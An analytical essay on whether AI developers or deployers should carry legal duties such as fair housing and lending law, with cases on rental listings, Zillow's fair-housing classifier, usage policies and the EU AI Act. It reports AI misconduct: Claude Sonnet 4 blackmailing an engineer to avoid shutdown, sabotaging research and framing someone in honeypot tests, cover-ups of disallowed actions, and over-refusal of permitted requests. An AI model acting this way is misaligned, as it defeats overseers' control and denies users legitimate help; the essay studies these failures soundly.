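A landlord can ignore a chatbot that says families make noisy tenants. But an agent that runs the landlord's inbox can turn families away itself, and perhaps nobody will read the emails until a family complains. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists worse recent conduct by Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

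O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan start with a loyal AI agent, one that follows its employer's instructions and acts in the employer's interest. Such an agent might obey the law only when doing so benefits its employer. They call an agent like this an "AI henchman" and compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. They expect people to want henchmen, because every legal constraint makes an agent less useful to its employer.

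Few of these employers would have to ask for anything illegal. The same article cites Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, who observed that people who delegate unethical work usually specify the result they want and ignore the method. A landlord who tells an agent to find tenants who won't ask for much gives it a reason to avoid disabled applicants, who may ask for accommodations they are legally entitled to.

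The argument is stronger for smaller deployers. A large bank has compliance staff who can write and test a system prompt. A landlord with six apartments may enter only the rents and the pet policy. Both get the same weights, so a duty the developer has trained in is present in the landlord's assistant too, even if the software fails to load the right document. Deployers also seem unlikely to wait until someone has made agents safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni predicted society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way of making them safe, and that this has not come true.

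When a landlord uses ChatGPT directly to write a listing, OpenAI is both the model's developer and its deployer, so no other company can build in the duty to follow housing law. That is a good reason for OpenAI to do it, though it could use ChatGPT's system prompt instead of training the duty into the model.

The alternative is to let deployers choose their own precautions and hold them liable when an agent breaks the law. The Cambridge participants disagreed about how well this would work. Some thought private companies would have enough incentive to take care under rules like those that make employers liable for their staff. Others pointed out that insurers will pay many of the claims, so liability will change behaviour only if insurers can price the risk or reduce it. They added that cyber insurance doesn't seem to have improved security much. Few disputed that liability is a weaker check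 on a government's AI agents than on its human officials.

The scholars are most confident about requiring AI agents to follow the law in government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want officials to verify that agents will obey the law, even when instructed otherwise, before giving them government power. The longer article puts the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law ahead of niche areas, and leaves open when a law-following requirement is justified outside high-stakes settings such as government. Their argument clearly covers a public housing authority that lets an agent rank its waiting list, but probably not a private broker. The ban on racial discrimination in housing is close to the core of American law, but the 30-day deadline for explaining a refused loan looks more like a niche rule. Using their argument to support trained-in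 duties across all four sectors stretches it.

### Law as the thing to train toward

Developers already train models to follow rules, mostly rules they wrote themselves. Kolt and colleagues object that companies choose these rules with little public input or scrutiny, whereas in a democracy, law comes from a process that outsiders can watch and take part in. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues add the practical advantages that law is set out in a short list of authoritative texts, is usually more exact than a moral principle, and has courts to settle disputes about it. For example, the Renters' Rights Act bars landlords in England from discriminating against renters on benefits, while a model that has learned only to be fair to renters has to guess whether that includes them.

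None of these scholars thinks the law is a complete guide to good behaviour. Kolt's group calls it a lower bound and says developers should add other safeguards.

One way to apply existing law is to have the model follow the rules that would bind a human doing the same thing, whether or not those rules bind an AI system. This works well for a rental listing but less well where the law depends on a person's role. A friend who reads someone's blood test has no duties under HIPAA, so treating a consumer chatbot like that friend leaves it with none either. A person can register as an adviser to give paid, personal investment advice, but a model can't. It would have to withhold such advice or rely on its deployer's registration, which it may have no way to check.

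O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also propose that the law impose duties directly on agents, making them "legal actors" with obligations but no rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for an existing analogue in Spanish law and questions whether law-following agents are technically feasible. Feasibility matters more here than legal status, because landlords, lenders, clinics and advisers already have the duties that their assistants would help them meet.

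### How a developer would do it

Earlier scholars often imagined programmers translating a few statutes into computer code. Language models can read statutes as written, so this translation is no longer necessary. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore favour giving AI agents a general disposition to obey the law. An agent would find the applicable rules, reason about them, comply, and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

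A developer could instead train the model to follow specific rules, such as that a rental listing must not express a preference for childless tenants. Specific rules are easy to illustrate and test, but they don't help with requests they don't cover. A general disposition to follow the law might cover even laws passed after training, provided the model recognises a legal question and can find the answer.

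The training methods are much the same for both. The developer writes down the principles, trains the model on documents that explain them, and then adds examples of lawful and unlawful conduct. A model can help produce these examples by drafting a listing, comparing it with the written principle and rewriting it. The developer then trains on the improved version.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader has to reward useful answers as well as penalise illegal text, because otherwise the model can get a perfect score by refusing everything.

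The model can also reason about the law when a request arrives. Some systems already retrieve their developer's written rules and work through them before answering. Kolt's survey suggests giving models regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law to consult in the same way. Training would then teach the model to check the law, and the deployment layer would provide the text. Even a strong supporter of model-level duties may therefore want to keep the legal databases outside the model.

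### Does the training carry over?

A general disposition is useful only if it works in situations the developer did not anticipate. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiments on this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They worked mainly with two older Claude models and a known fault. In fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Each scenario, called a honeypot, gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers further trained copies of the model in different ways and measured how often each copy misbehaved, averaged over the three honeypots.

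| Further training | Amount of text (tokens, roughly word fragments) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Transcripts of an AI declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the AI gives more of its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

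Training on examples of good conduct had little effect unless the examples also gave the reasons for it, and then the effect was large. In the last row's data, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Surprisingly, training on this data improved the model's own conduct as an agent as much as training on 28 times as much honeypot data did. It also improved the model's results on a separate automated audit of other misbehaviour, which training on honeypots did not reliably do.

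The quality of the advice mattered. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and when Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent. They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

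This evidence is encouraging but indirect for a developer that wants its model to respect the Fair Housing Act. The honeypots test whether a model resists the temptation to do something almost everyone knows is wrong, such as blackmail, whereas a model that writes "ideal for a couple without children" has probably just failed to notice a legal problem. This kind of training should help most when a landlord tells the model to do something it already recognises as illegal, such as charging families a larger deposit. It would help less with an obscure local rule unless the developer also taught the model that rule. Documents may be better than chat transcripts for teaching such rules, since the researchers found that they taught the constitution's contents more effectively.

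Deployers should be concerned that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Businesses often name their own assistants, so a duty trained into the model may hold less reliably under those names than supporters of this approach assume. Anthropic has changed its training since that model, but a cautious deployer could run the same tests under the name Claude and under its own assistant's name.

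Other work suggests that developers can influence how models generalise from their training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Similarly, the same lawful rental listings might teach one model to obey housing law and another only to sound welcoming, depending on the documents used earlier in training.

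In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten measurable faults. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), one of the ten faults was privacy violation, which is at least related to the duties of a clinic.

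Lindsey is less optimistic, writing in the same December post that lists recent misconduct that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general remark in a statement of research priorities, with less detail behind it than the experiments. But Lindsey works at the company that ran them and was writing seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. The remark is also compatible with that study, in which the most obvious method fixed the model's behaviour on the test but not much else. A developer that has trained a model to write lawful rental listings would be unwise to assume that it will also handle mortgage enquiries lawfully.

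### Outdated law and unjust law

The law keeps changing after a model's training ends, as it did when Regulation B lost its effects test. Supporters reply that the developer should train in the disposition and let the model look up the rules. Some older test results favour this approach. The 2025 article reports that on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time but recalled rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Models have improved considerably since then, but even a better model can't recall a statute passed after its training ended.

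The reply is a good one, but it depends on someone keeping the legal database current, and the landlord with six apartments won't. If the developer doesn't either, the careless deployers who motivated the argument will have assistants that are designed to follow the law but can't look up what it currently requires.

A more serious worry is that some laws should be disobeyed. Until 1948, American courts enforced covenants that kept Black families from buying homes in white neighbourhoods, and an estate agent who strictly followed the law would have respected them. A government today could order landlords' AI assistants to report tenants who belong to a disfavoured religion.

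The scholars have partly anticipated this. Kolt and colleagues base their case on rules from legitimate institutions. They also treat law as a minimum, so a developer can still train a model to decline things that are legal but cruel. The 2025 article does not call for obedience to every law. These answers are weaker when an unjust law requires an act, as in the reporting example, than when it only permits one, because refusing a required act is itself illegal.

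To generate their best honeypot transcripts, Kutasov and colleagues told the model to object openly to a rule it found unjust and argue for changing it, but to leave the final decision to humans. This middle course seems right for a rule that is clumsy or somewhat unfair, but it does nothing to protect a tenant whose landlord and government both want the assistant to report her. OpenAI's red-line principles would allow the assistant to refuse in that case.

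Developers probably can't avoid deciding which laws a model may disobey. A duty to obey only democratic law would not be enough, because the United States held elections throughout the years when its courts enforced racial covenants.

### Refusals, interpretation and retraining

A model that has learned to avoid illegal acts may also avoid lawful tasks that resemble them, such as explaining steering to new letting agents. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's early 2025 figures for GPT-4.5, which correctly refused 85 to 99 percent of forbidden requests but complied with only 71 to 85 percent of permitted ones. GPT-4.5 is long out of date, but developers still face this trade-off. Supporters reply that developers measure both kinds of error and can train against both. The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* is promising because its answers help people with awkward problems instead of turning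 them away. However, the honeypots measured only misconduct, so they can't show whether the training made the model too cautious.

An assistant may also refuse some groups more often than others. The workshop proceedings describe a model that learns, without anyone intending it, that men commit more violent crime than women, and then denies a man a request that it would grant a woman. A lender's assistant that more readily suspected fraud when an applicant had a foreign name would discriminate while trying to prevent a crime. Paired tests could reveal this discrimination, but only if someone ran them on refusals.

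Even correct compliance can be a problem when it is automatic. Legislators pass many rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively. If software policed every breach of the GDPR, some rarely enforced provisions would have effects their drafters never intended. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues conclude that, for many laws at least, agents probably shouldn't obey perfectly. This argument is more persuasive for paperwork than for discrimination, since few people would defend a landlord's freedom to reject even the occasional family because of its race.

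Training a model in legal duties also requires its developer, a private company, to interpret the law, for instance by deciding whether the model should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose. A bank that misreads Regulation B is responsible for its own loans, but a developer's misreading could affect every bank that uses the model. Supporters can answer that developers already interpret rules, and that outsiders can at least check an interpretation against a public statute. This answer is convincing where the law is settled, as it largely is for discriminatory advertising, but not for disparate impact in lending, on which the CFPB and many states disagree. A developer would do better to train the model to point out that disagreement and leave the choice to the bank's lawyers.

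A deployer who can change the weights can also remove legal duties the developer trained into the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Chen and colleagues gave their agents about 30 minutes on a single processor to train each fix, and undoing one might well take as little computation. The 2025 article proposes penalties for using henchmen, proof of law-following before an agent goes into some high-stakes settings, and technical measures to keep henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. The last of these would do little to stop a landlord, who could run a small model on an office computer. But a landlord who retrains a model to reject families creates good evidence of his own intent, and trained-in duties could still help careless landlords, who will mostly use the model without changing it.

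## The case for leaving local law to the deployer

The case for leaving local law to the deployer is that the deployer has most of the facts that determine which law its assistant must follow. A real estate brokerage in Cincinnati knows where its homes are, what its Ohio licence allows, and that the people who write to it want somewhere to live. A developer has none of these facts when it trains a model that thousands of other businesses will also use. Developers' contracts already reflect this difference.

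### Role, licence and speed

The deployer's role can decide whether a rule applies at all. Anyone may ask a friend which part of Seattle is good for Latino families, and the friend may answer. The American property website Zillow, in *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs* (2024), notes that housing law covers the same question once it becomes part of a property transaction. Zillow suggests asking whether it would be illegal for an estate agent or a loan officer to do the same thing. A student writing an essay on segregation in Seattle may need the answer that a brokerage must not give. The student could lose that legitimate answer if the developer trained the brokerage's rule into the weights, but not if the brokerage put the rule in its own product.

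The brokerage also has a licence to protect. *The Fair Housing Question* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Michael Akinwumi, chief AI officer of the National Fair Housing Alliance, told estate agents in a webinar that "your license does not transfer to the AI vendor". In his view, the Fair Housing Act holds the professionals accountable, not the AI they use. An estate agent who could lose a licence has a strong reason to learn the local rule, and has usually had some training in it.

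Deployers can also change a rule much faster than developers can. When Regulation B lost its effects test in July 2026, a bank whose lawyers had prepared for the change could edit its assistant's instructions the same morning. Retraining a model takes far longer, and editing the system prompt of the developer's own consumer app would not have changed the bank's product. If either lawsuit against the change succeeds, the bank can restore the old instructions just as quickly.

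The law also leaves businesses some choice about how cautious to be. One bank may keep analysing its loan policies for disparate impact because it lends in states where disparate impact is still illegal, and another may decide to stop. Each bank bears the consequences if it misjudges the legal risk, so it has a better claim than the developer to make the decision.

### What the contracts and usage policies require

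Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require Anthropic to obey the laws on providing the service and the customer to obey the laws on using it. The customer must also judge whether the model's output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it, and must warn its users that the model's factual statements may be false or out of date. Anthropic supplies the model "as is" and does not promise that its answers are accurate. The terms date from 17 June 2025 and had not changed when ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, captured them on 21 October 2026.

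The terms on lawsuits are harsher for a small business than this division suggests. If a rejected tenant sues the landlord, Anthropic has no duty to help, because it promises to defend customers only against intellectual property claims. If the tenant sues Anthropic and the claim concerns a breach of the usage policy, the landlord may have to defend Anthropic and pay the judgment. An illegal rejection would normally breach that policy, which forbids discriminatory practices and violations of applicable law. The landlord's obligation shrinks to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's violation of the law.

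Most other liability between Anthropic and the customer is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the limit doesn't cover the duty to defend. A landlord who pays $50 a month could recover at most $600 from Anthropic for a faulty answer, yet owe Anthropic the full cost of a discrimination judgment. The contract doesn't bind the tenant or the regulator, because neither agreed to it.

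Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, adds requirements for recommendations it calls high-risk. A qualified person with the authority to change each recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must hold a licence if the law requires one for the activity. The deployer must also tell the person affected that it used AI. Anthropic tells customers to follow local law wherever it conflicts with these requirements or adds to them.

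In housing, the requirements cover approving, denying or ranking applications, ending a tenancy, and starting an eviction or foreclosure. In credit, they cover approving or refusing a loan, setting its amount or rate, and producing a credit score for such a decision. A bank that automates only its approvals must still have them reviewed, because Anthropic waives review of favourable decisions only for certain insurance, healthcare and public benefit cases.

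A surprisingly wide exemption removes the need for review when the model applies a fixed rule and exercises no judgement about the individual. The landlord's instruction to screen out everyone without a full-time job seems to qualify, even though this kind of rule can cause a disparate impact. Anthropic's general ban on illegal and discriminatory use would still apply, but no qualified person would have to review each rejection.

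OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The sensitive areas include housing, credit and medicine. The previous version, *Usage policies* (2025), referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights or access to essential services. An AI agent that submits a loan application for a customer may therefore need a human reviewer even if it makes no decisions.

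OpenAI also forbids businesses from offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This rule addresses the gap in its Model Spec that lets an unregistered business instruct the model to give full investment recommendations. The model may still obey, but the business would break its agreement with OpenAI.

Neither company tells deployers what Ohio's housing law is or checks in advance that they know it. Both monitor use and can cut off customers who break the rules. But a reviewer normally reads the draft after it has left the developer's servers, so the developer can't easily tell whether anyone reviewed it.

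### One request through the deployment layer

Suppose the Cincinnati brokerage offers a listing assistant on its website. A woman writes that she and her husband are moving from Michigan with two children, that they are Muslim, and that they can pay $1,800 a month. She asks for "a neighbourhood with people like us". She might mean other Muslims, other young families, or people on similar incomes. She doesn't name a protected characteristic in her question, but she revealed two earlier. The brokerage wants the assistant to help her without using her religion to choose an area.

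The software first establishes the place, here the homes' location, and the role, which the brokerage can enter once as a setting. This keeps the assistant from applying Michigan law because she is writing from there, or from treating her question as small talk. It is less reliable near a border. Kentucky is just across the river from downtown Cincinnati, so a search by commuting time will return homes in both states, and the software must load both sets of rules or ask her which side she would consider.

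Next, the software fetches the rules for that place and date. A useful entry gives the jurisdiction, the rule's start and end dates, a reference to the statute, and a plain-language instruction that a lawyer has approved. Ohio's protection of ancestry could matter here, since "people like us" might mean people whose families came from the same country. But the assistant can't tell from the rules what she meant, and if nobody has updated them, it will follow an old rule with no sign that anything is wrong.

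The software then puts the rules in the system prompt, where they have the deployer's authority. OpenAI's models don't give retrieved documents that authority by default. The wording needs care. In 2024, Zillow described a prompt that told a model to politely refuse any query that referred to a protected class. The model refused all three of Zillow's sample queries, including one from someone looking for a home with accessible features. With that prompt, it might also refuse the Muslim family, denying them help that other home seekers get. The brokerage would do better to tell the model to ask what the family wants nearby, search for that, and never recommend an area because of who lives there. A capable model will usually do this, but its answers vary from one run to the next, so the brokerage can't rely on the prompt alone.

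The fourth safeguard is the deployer's control over the model's tools. The model doesn't contain the brokerage's current listings, so it must call a search tool, and the brokerage decides which search terms the tool accepts. If the tool accepts price, bedrooms and distance to an address but not residents' religion, the model can't use it to rank areas by religion. A landlord can likewise keep the number of children out of the tool that calculates deposits. Zillow similarly controls which listing fields its ChatGPT app displays, though it does so to comply with the listing services' rules.

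This control has a gap because the model can choose a neighbourhood from what it learned in training and search for it by name. It can also interpret neutral words differently for different people. In the webinar that Larsen covered, Akinwumi warned that "good school" and "safe area" can act as proxies for protected characteristics, and that in tests of AI models, racial steering got worse as users revealed more about themselves. The brokerage could delete the family's religion before passing the conversation to the model, but if it deleted every protected characteristic, a wheelchair user would have to explain again why she needs a ground-floor flat. Deployers also have a commercial reason to keep such details. Zillow (2026) advertises that its new assistant, Zillow AI mode, remembers preferences across sessions.

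The software checks the model's draft before the woman sees it. If the draft contains "Many Muslim families live here, so you will feel at home", a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) should flag the sentence, and the software can replace it. But the draft might instead praise an area's friendly streets, good schools and international supermarkets, and none of these phrases is objectionable alone. The recommendation would still be steering if the model had chosen that area because of her religion and would have sent a Christian family with the same budget elsewhere, but nobody can establish that from a single answer.

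Bagalkotkar, Karmakar and colleagues (2024) give a real example of this problem in *FairHome*. They asked a language model for the top two areas in Seattle preferred by Black, white and Asian families. It recommended the Central District and Rainier Valley for Black families, Capitol Hill and Greenwood for white families, and Queen Anne and Belltown for Asian families. Nothing in the model's praise for Capitol Hill's arts scene would trigger a filter. Checking the tone wouldn't help much either. In early work on property descriptions, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) found that models wrote very positively however much information the prompt contained. To find the different treatment in Seattle, a deployer would need to run paired tests separately from live conversations.

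If the software flags the draft, or the woman asks again, it can hand her over to a licensed agent, who can ask what she means and may know which areas have both a mosque and a playground within walking distance. That is more useful than one reply Zillow suggests, which tells her that the assistant can't help but she is free to do her own research. But handing her over costs money, the agent may be unavailable when she writes, and the agent could also steer her. Anthropic's review requirement doesn't apply here because suggesting a neighbourhood isn't on its housing list, so the brokerage must decide when to involve a person.

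Finally, the software logs the conversation, the search terms, the draft, the result of the check and the version of the rules it used. If a lawyer later discovers that the Ohio entry was wrong for two weeks, the brokerage can use the log to find everyone who got an answer based on that entry, although the log doesn't protect the woman during the conversation. The log also records the family's religion, which the brokerage must now keep secure. In Europe, that would be special-category data under the GDPR.

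### Zillow's fair housing classifier

Zillow has published unusually full details of how it checks questions and drafts. Bagalkotkar and colleagues at Zillow fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on about 75,000 examples labelled compliant or non-compliant. Real questions from search engines and Zillow's earlier ChatGPT plug-in seldom broke the rules, so the researchers used violations written by legal experts and made more by inserting phrases from a list of protected characteristics and discriminatory expressions into harmless questions.

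They then compared the classifier with a list of blocked phrases and with several general-purpose models, on a sample of 100 queries.

| Method | Share of violations it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Block list | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-4, question only | 38% | 100% |
| GPT-4, with labelled examples in the prompt | 60% | 81% |
| Mistral Large, with labelled examples in the prompt | 78% | 91% |
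| Zillow's classifier | 84% | 100% |

The published percentages fit a sample with 50 violations, of which the classifier would have missed eight. With so few cases, the true share it catches could plausibly be between about 70 and 90 percent. The comparison with GPT-4 and Mistral Large is out of date, since current models are far more capable. The block list's result is still relevant, because such lists haven't improved. Zillow explains that blocking the word "Indian" to prevent ethnic steering would also block searches in Indian Wells, California. It recommends using the list only for the worst phrases and other methods for anything that depends on context.

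Critics argue that filters fail on indirect wording, and the way Zillow built its examples supports them. A classifier trained largely on inserted phrases has been trained on far more phrases like "Christian neighbourhoods" than hints. It might still flag the woman's question, because one of the examples that Bagalkotkar and colleagues label non-compliant is "recommend real estate agents who look like me". But the software would then probably show her a prepared refusal, when the brokerage could have helped her by asking about mosques and playgrounds. Zillow's own labelling guidelines generally allow looking for a home near a place of worship, but not preferring a particular religious community.

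A deployer could improve the check by giving it the whole conversation or by replacing BERT with a current general-purpose model. Both changes would make it slower and more expensive, and Zillow wanted a fast model because the check runs during the conversation. In training, the researchers labelled answers one sentence at a time because the classifier had difficulty connecting a long answer's label with the offending sentence. Labelling single sentences makes explicit violations easier to find but removes the context needed to interpret "people like us".

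Some of the labels are debatable too. The researchers marked a list of "rental options for single mom" under $1,000 as non-compliant. A filter meant to protect families could block a useful answer to a single mother who mentions her children while looking for something affordable.

A more basic problem for the deployer's case is that the published classifier doesn't apply local law, because it takes only text as input, not a location. The researchers labelled "vouchers not accepted for this unit" as non-compliant, which is correct where a state or city protects tenants who receive housing assistance, but in many other places a landlord may legally write that sentence. Using one strict standard everywhere is sensible for a national website, but a developer could train the same standard into a model. Zillow has the deployer's advantages of a licence and direct contact with customers, but this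 part of its system doesn't use its local knowledge.

Zillow now uses the classifier in at least two products. The company reported in March 2026 that the classifier checks both customers' questions and the assistant's answers in Zillow AI mode, which was then in a limited test, with a wider release planned that year. It also noted that it operates as a licensed brokerage. Stevens (2025), testifying to Congress for Zillow, said the company had also built the classifier into its app inside ChatGPT. Zillow combines the classifier there with written fair housing instructions and continuing tests, and concedes that "no AI system is completely foolproof".

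Zillow's ChatGPT app shows how a deployer can lose control when its product runs inside another company's assistant. Zillow designed the display and chose its fields, but reporters at Real Estate News (2025) asked the app for homes in one market and price range and, after a series of further questions, got a downloadable file of 100 listings. The reporters were interested in data rights, but fair housing safeguards could have the same weakness. A user might look at listings through Zillow's app and then ask ChatGPT itself which of those areas would suit people like her, and Zillow may not be able to check ChatGPT's answer.

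### Clinics and brokers

A clinic has to sign a business associate agreement before any software runs, because no system prompt can replace one. Its most important control on the assistant's tools is to let them retrieve only the logged-in patient's records. If the assistant opened someone else's file, even an excellent filter on the wording of its replies would not undo the breach.

Human review then depends on what the patient asks. If the woman in Columbus asks her hospital's assistant whether her blood test means her kidneys are getting worse, the assistant would have to interpret her results. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review an answer that uses test results to diagnose or guide treatment. If her doctor has already told her she has kidney disease and she asks what the term means, the assistant can explain without review. HIPAA doesn't make this distinction, so the hospital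 would be following its supplier's policy as well as the law. If she asks Claude the blood test question in Anthropic's own app, there is no hospital to supply the reviewer.

For a broker, Anthropic's policy closely matches the distinction in *Lowe*. The assistant may explain how investing works without review, as long as it doesn't apply the explanation to the customer's circumstances. A qualified reviewer must check any personalised recommendation to buy, sell or hold a particular investment. The assistant could tell the 58-year-old customer why it is risky to keep most of one's savings in a single company, but it would send her question about whether to sell her employer's stock to a registered representative, with a draft reply. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, reminded its members in a June 2024 notice that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other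 technology, so a broker still has to supervise what an assistant writes to customers.

Careful supervision takes a lot of reviewers' time. A representative who has to approve several hundred drafts a day will probably start approving them without reading them. The broker can check for this by counting how often reviewers change a draft and by occasionally inserting a draft with a deliberate mistake. If reviewers approve the drafts with mistakes, the broker is meeting the review requirement only formally.

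### Landlords without lawyers, and landlords who don't care

The landlord with six apartments won't build a dated rule set or train a classifier. Zillow had lawyers to write its labelling guidelines, and one of its legal experts had spent more than a decade implementing fair housing law at a federal enforcement agency. The usual reply is that small landlords can rent software from a company that serves thousands of them and can afford a lawyer. That company could start with Zillow's open-source classifier. It would still have to design a good answer for the woman from Michigan, because Zillow's *Breaking new ground in generative AI* lets whoever builds the system decide how the assistant responds after a flag.

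This reply is persuasive for common rules, but it weakens the original argument. The software company doesn't hold the landlord's licence, if he needs one, and it may be no closer to Cincinnati than the developer. It doesn't know whether he lives in the building, which can determine whether he is exempt from parts of the Fair Housing Act. When he signs up, it could ask for the address, the number of apartments and whether he lives there, and refuse to activate the assistant until he answers. A busy landlord might still give a wrong answer, but he would at least be answering questions about his own building rather than about the law.

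A landlord who wants to avoid renting to families is a harder case, because he controls the whole deployment layer. He can remove the housing rules from the system prompt, add the number of children as an input to the deposit tool and delete the logs. Supporters of deployer responsibility can fairly reply that he could also give illegal orders to a human letting agent, and that the law already punishes him for it. But the agent might refuse, warn the family or later testify against him, whereas an assistant that leaves local law entirely to its deployer would follow the orders.

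The developer's contract is a weak substitute for that agent's conscience. Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the law, but only if it notices. An instruction to charge families a larger deposit is easy to recognise, but a request for "quiet, settled tenants" could come from a landlord whose building has thin walls or from one who doesn't want children there. If a landlord gives the deposit instruction and Anthropic's monitoring misses it, the family's only protection during the conversation is a refusal that the developer has trained into the model, because the landlord can't remove that training from a model he rents.

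## The case for dividing duties by who controls what

A developer can protect families from landlords who ignore the law by training a model to refuse unlawful requests, but that training can't establish whether an honest landlord's building is exempt, because the answer depends on facts the developer doesn't have. Several laws therefore assign each duty separately among the companies involved. The main argument for this is that each duty should go to the party that can prevent a breach at the lowest cost.

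### The cheapest precaution

The idea comes from the economics of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for an accident, meaning the party who could have prevented it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they are likely to prevent.

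Suppose 1,000 landlords use the same model, and each would have to pay a lawyer $200 to stop it from writing listings that exclude children. If the developer could train the model to avoid such listings for $50,000, the developer should do it, because the landlords would spend $200,000 in total. But if the rule depends on whether the landlord lives in the building, each landlord can answer that in a few seconds, while the developer would have to investigate 1,000 buildings.

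A shared duty makes sense when the two parties' safeguards catch different mistakes. If training stops 90 of every 100 illegal listings and a landlord's filter catches nine of the remaining ten, only one gets through. But if the filter misses the same indirect wording that the model missed, all ten could get through, and the landlord would have wasted his money on the filter.

Four criteria for dividing duties follow from what prevention requires: who knows the facts that make the rule apply, who can change what the assistant does, who can do so before the next breach, and who can prove afterwards that the change was made. Proof matters because a regulator can't enforce a duty if nobody can tell whether a company has met it.

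These criteria often point to different companies. A bank's lawyers know that Regulation B has changed, but only the developer can change the weights of a model the bank rents. Sharing information is usually easier than transferring control, so the bank puts the new rule in its system prompt and the developer tells the bank what the model does badly. Much of the recent legislation consists of duties to share such information.

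### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. These include giving businesses that build on the model enough documentation to understand its limits and meet their own obligations.

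The Act divides duties in most detail for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III. The list includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, except to detect fraud. It doesn't include choosing private tenants or giving investment advice.

The provider of a credit-scoring system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, build in logging and human oversight, and write instructions for use. A bank that deploys the system must follow the instructions, have trained people oversee it, tell applicants about it, and assess its effects on their fundamental rights before first using it. The bank must also keep the system's logs and make sure the input data are relevant, but only to the extent that it controls them.

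A bank can become a provider under the EU AI Act without training a model. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways: putting its own brand on another company's system, substantially modifying it, or repurposing it for a high-risk use. If the bank in Munich writes a system prompt that tells a general-purpose assistant to score loan applicants, it has probably repurposed the assistant for a high-risk use. Treating the bank as the provider is reasonable because it chose the use and knows its applicants, but it must then vouch for a model it can't inspect. The Act requires the original supplier to help with information and technical access, unless the supplier has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

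The credit-scoring rules do not bind the bank yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The technical standards that would help providers comply were late, and only one had appeared by that update.

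The same regulation also treats deployers as a possible source of bias, and allows them to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct it. This helps with the fourth criterion, because a bank needs such data to prove that it treats ethnic groups alike.

A ban on AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented, in force since 2 December 2026, follows the division by control more closely than the credit rules do. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system to make such images. A provider also breaks it if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has no reasonable safeguards, which could include refusal training and output filters. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the images. Legislators could write a similar steering rule that requires providers to prevent discriminatory recommendations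 that anyone can reproduce. The lenient treatment of deployers would work badly for housing, because a careless brokerage can do as much harm as a malicious one.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's first AI law, enacted in 2024, would have required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The state delayed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, but the law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

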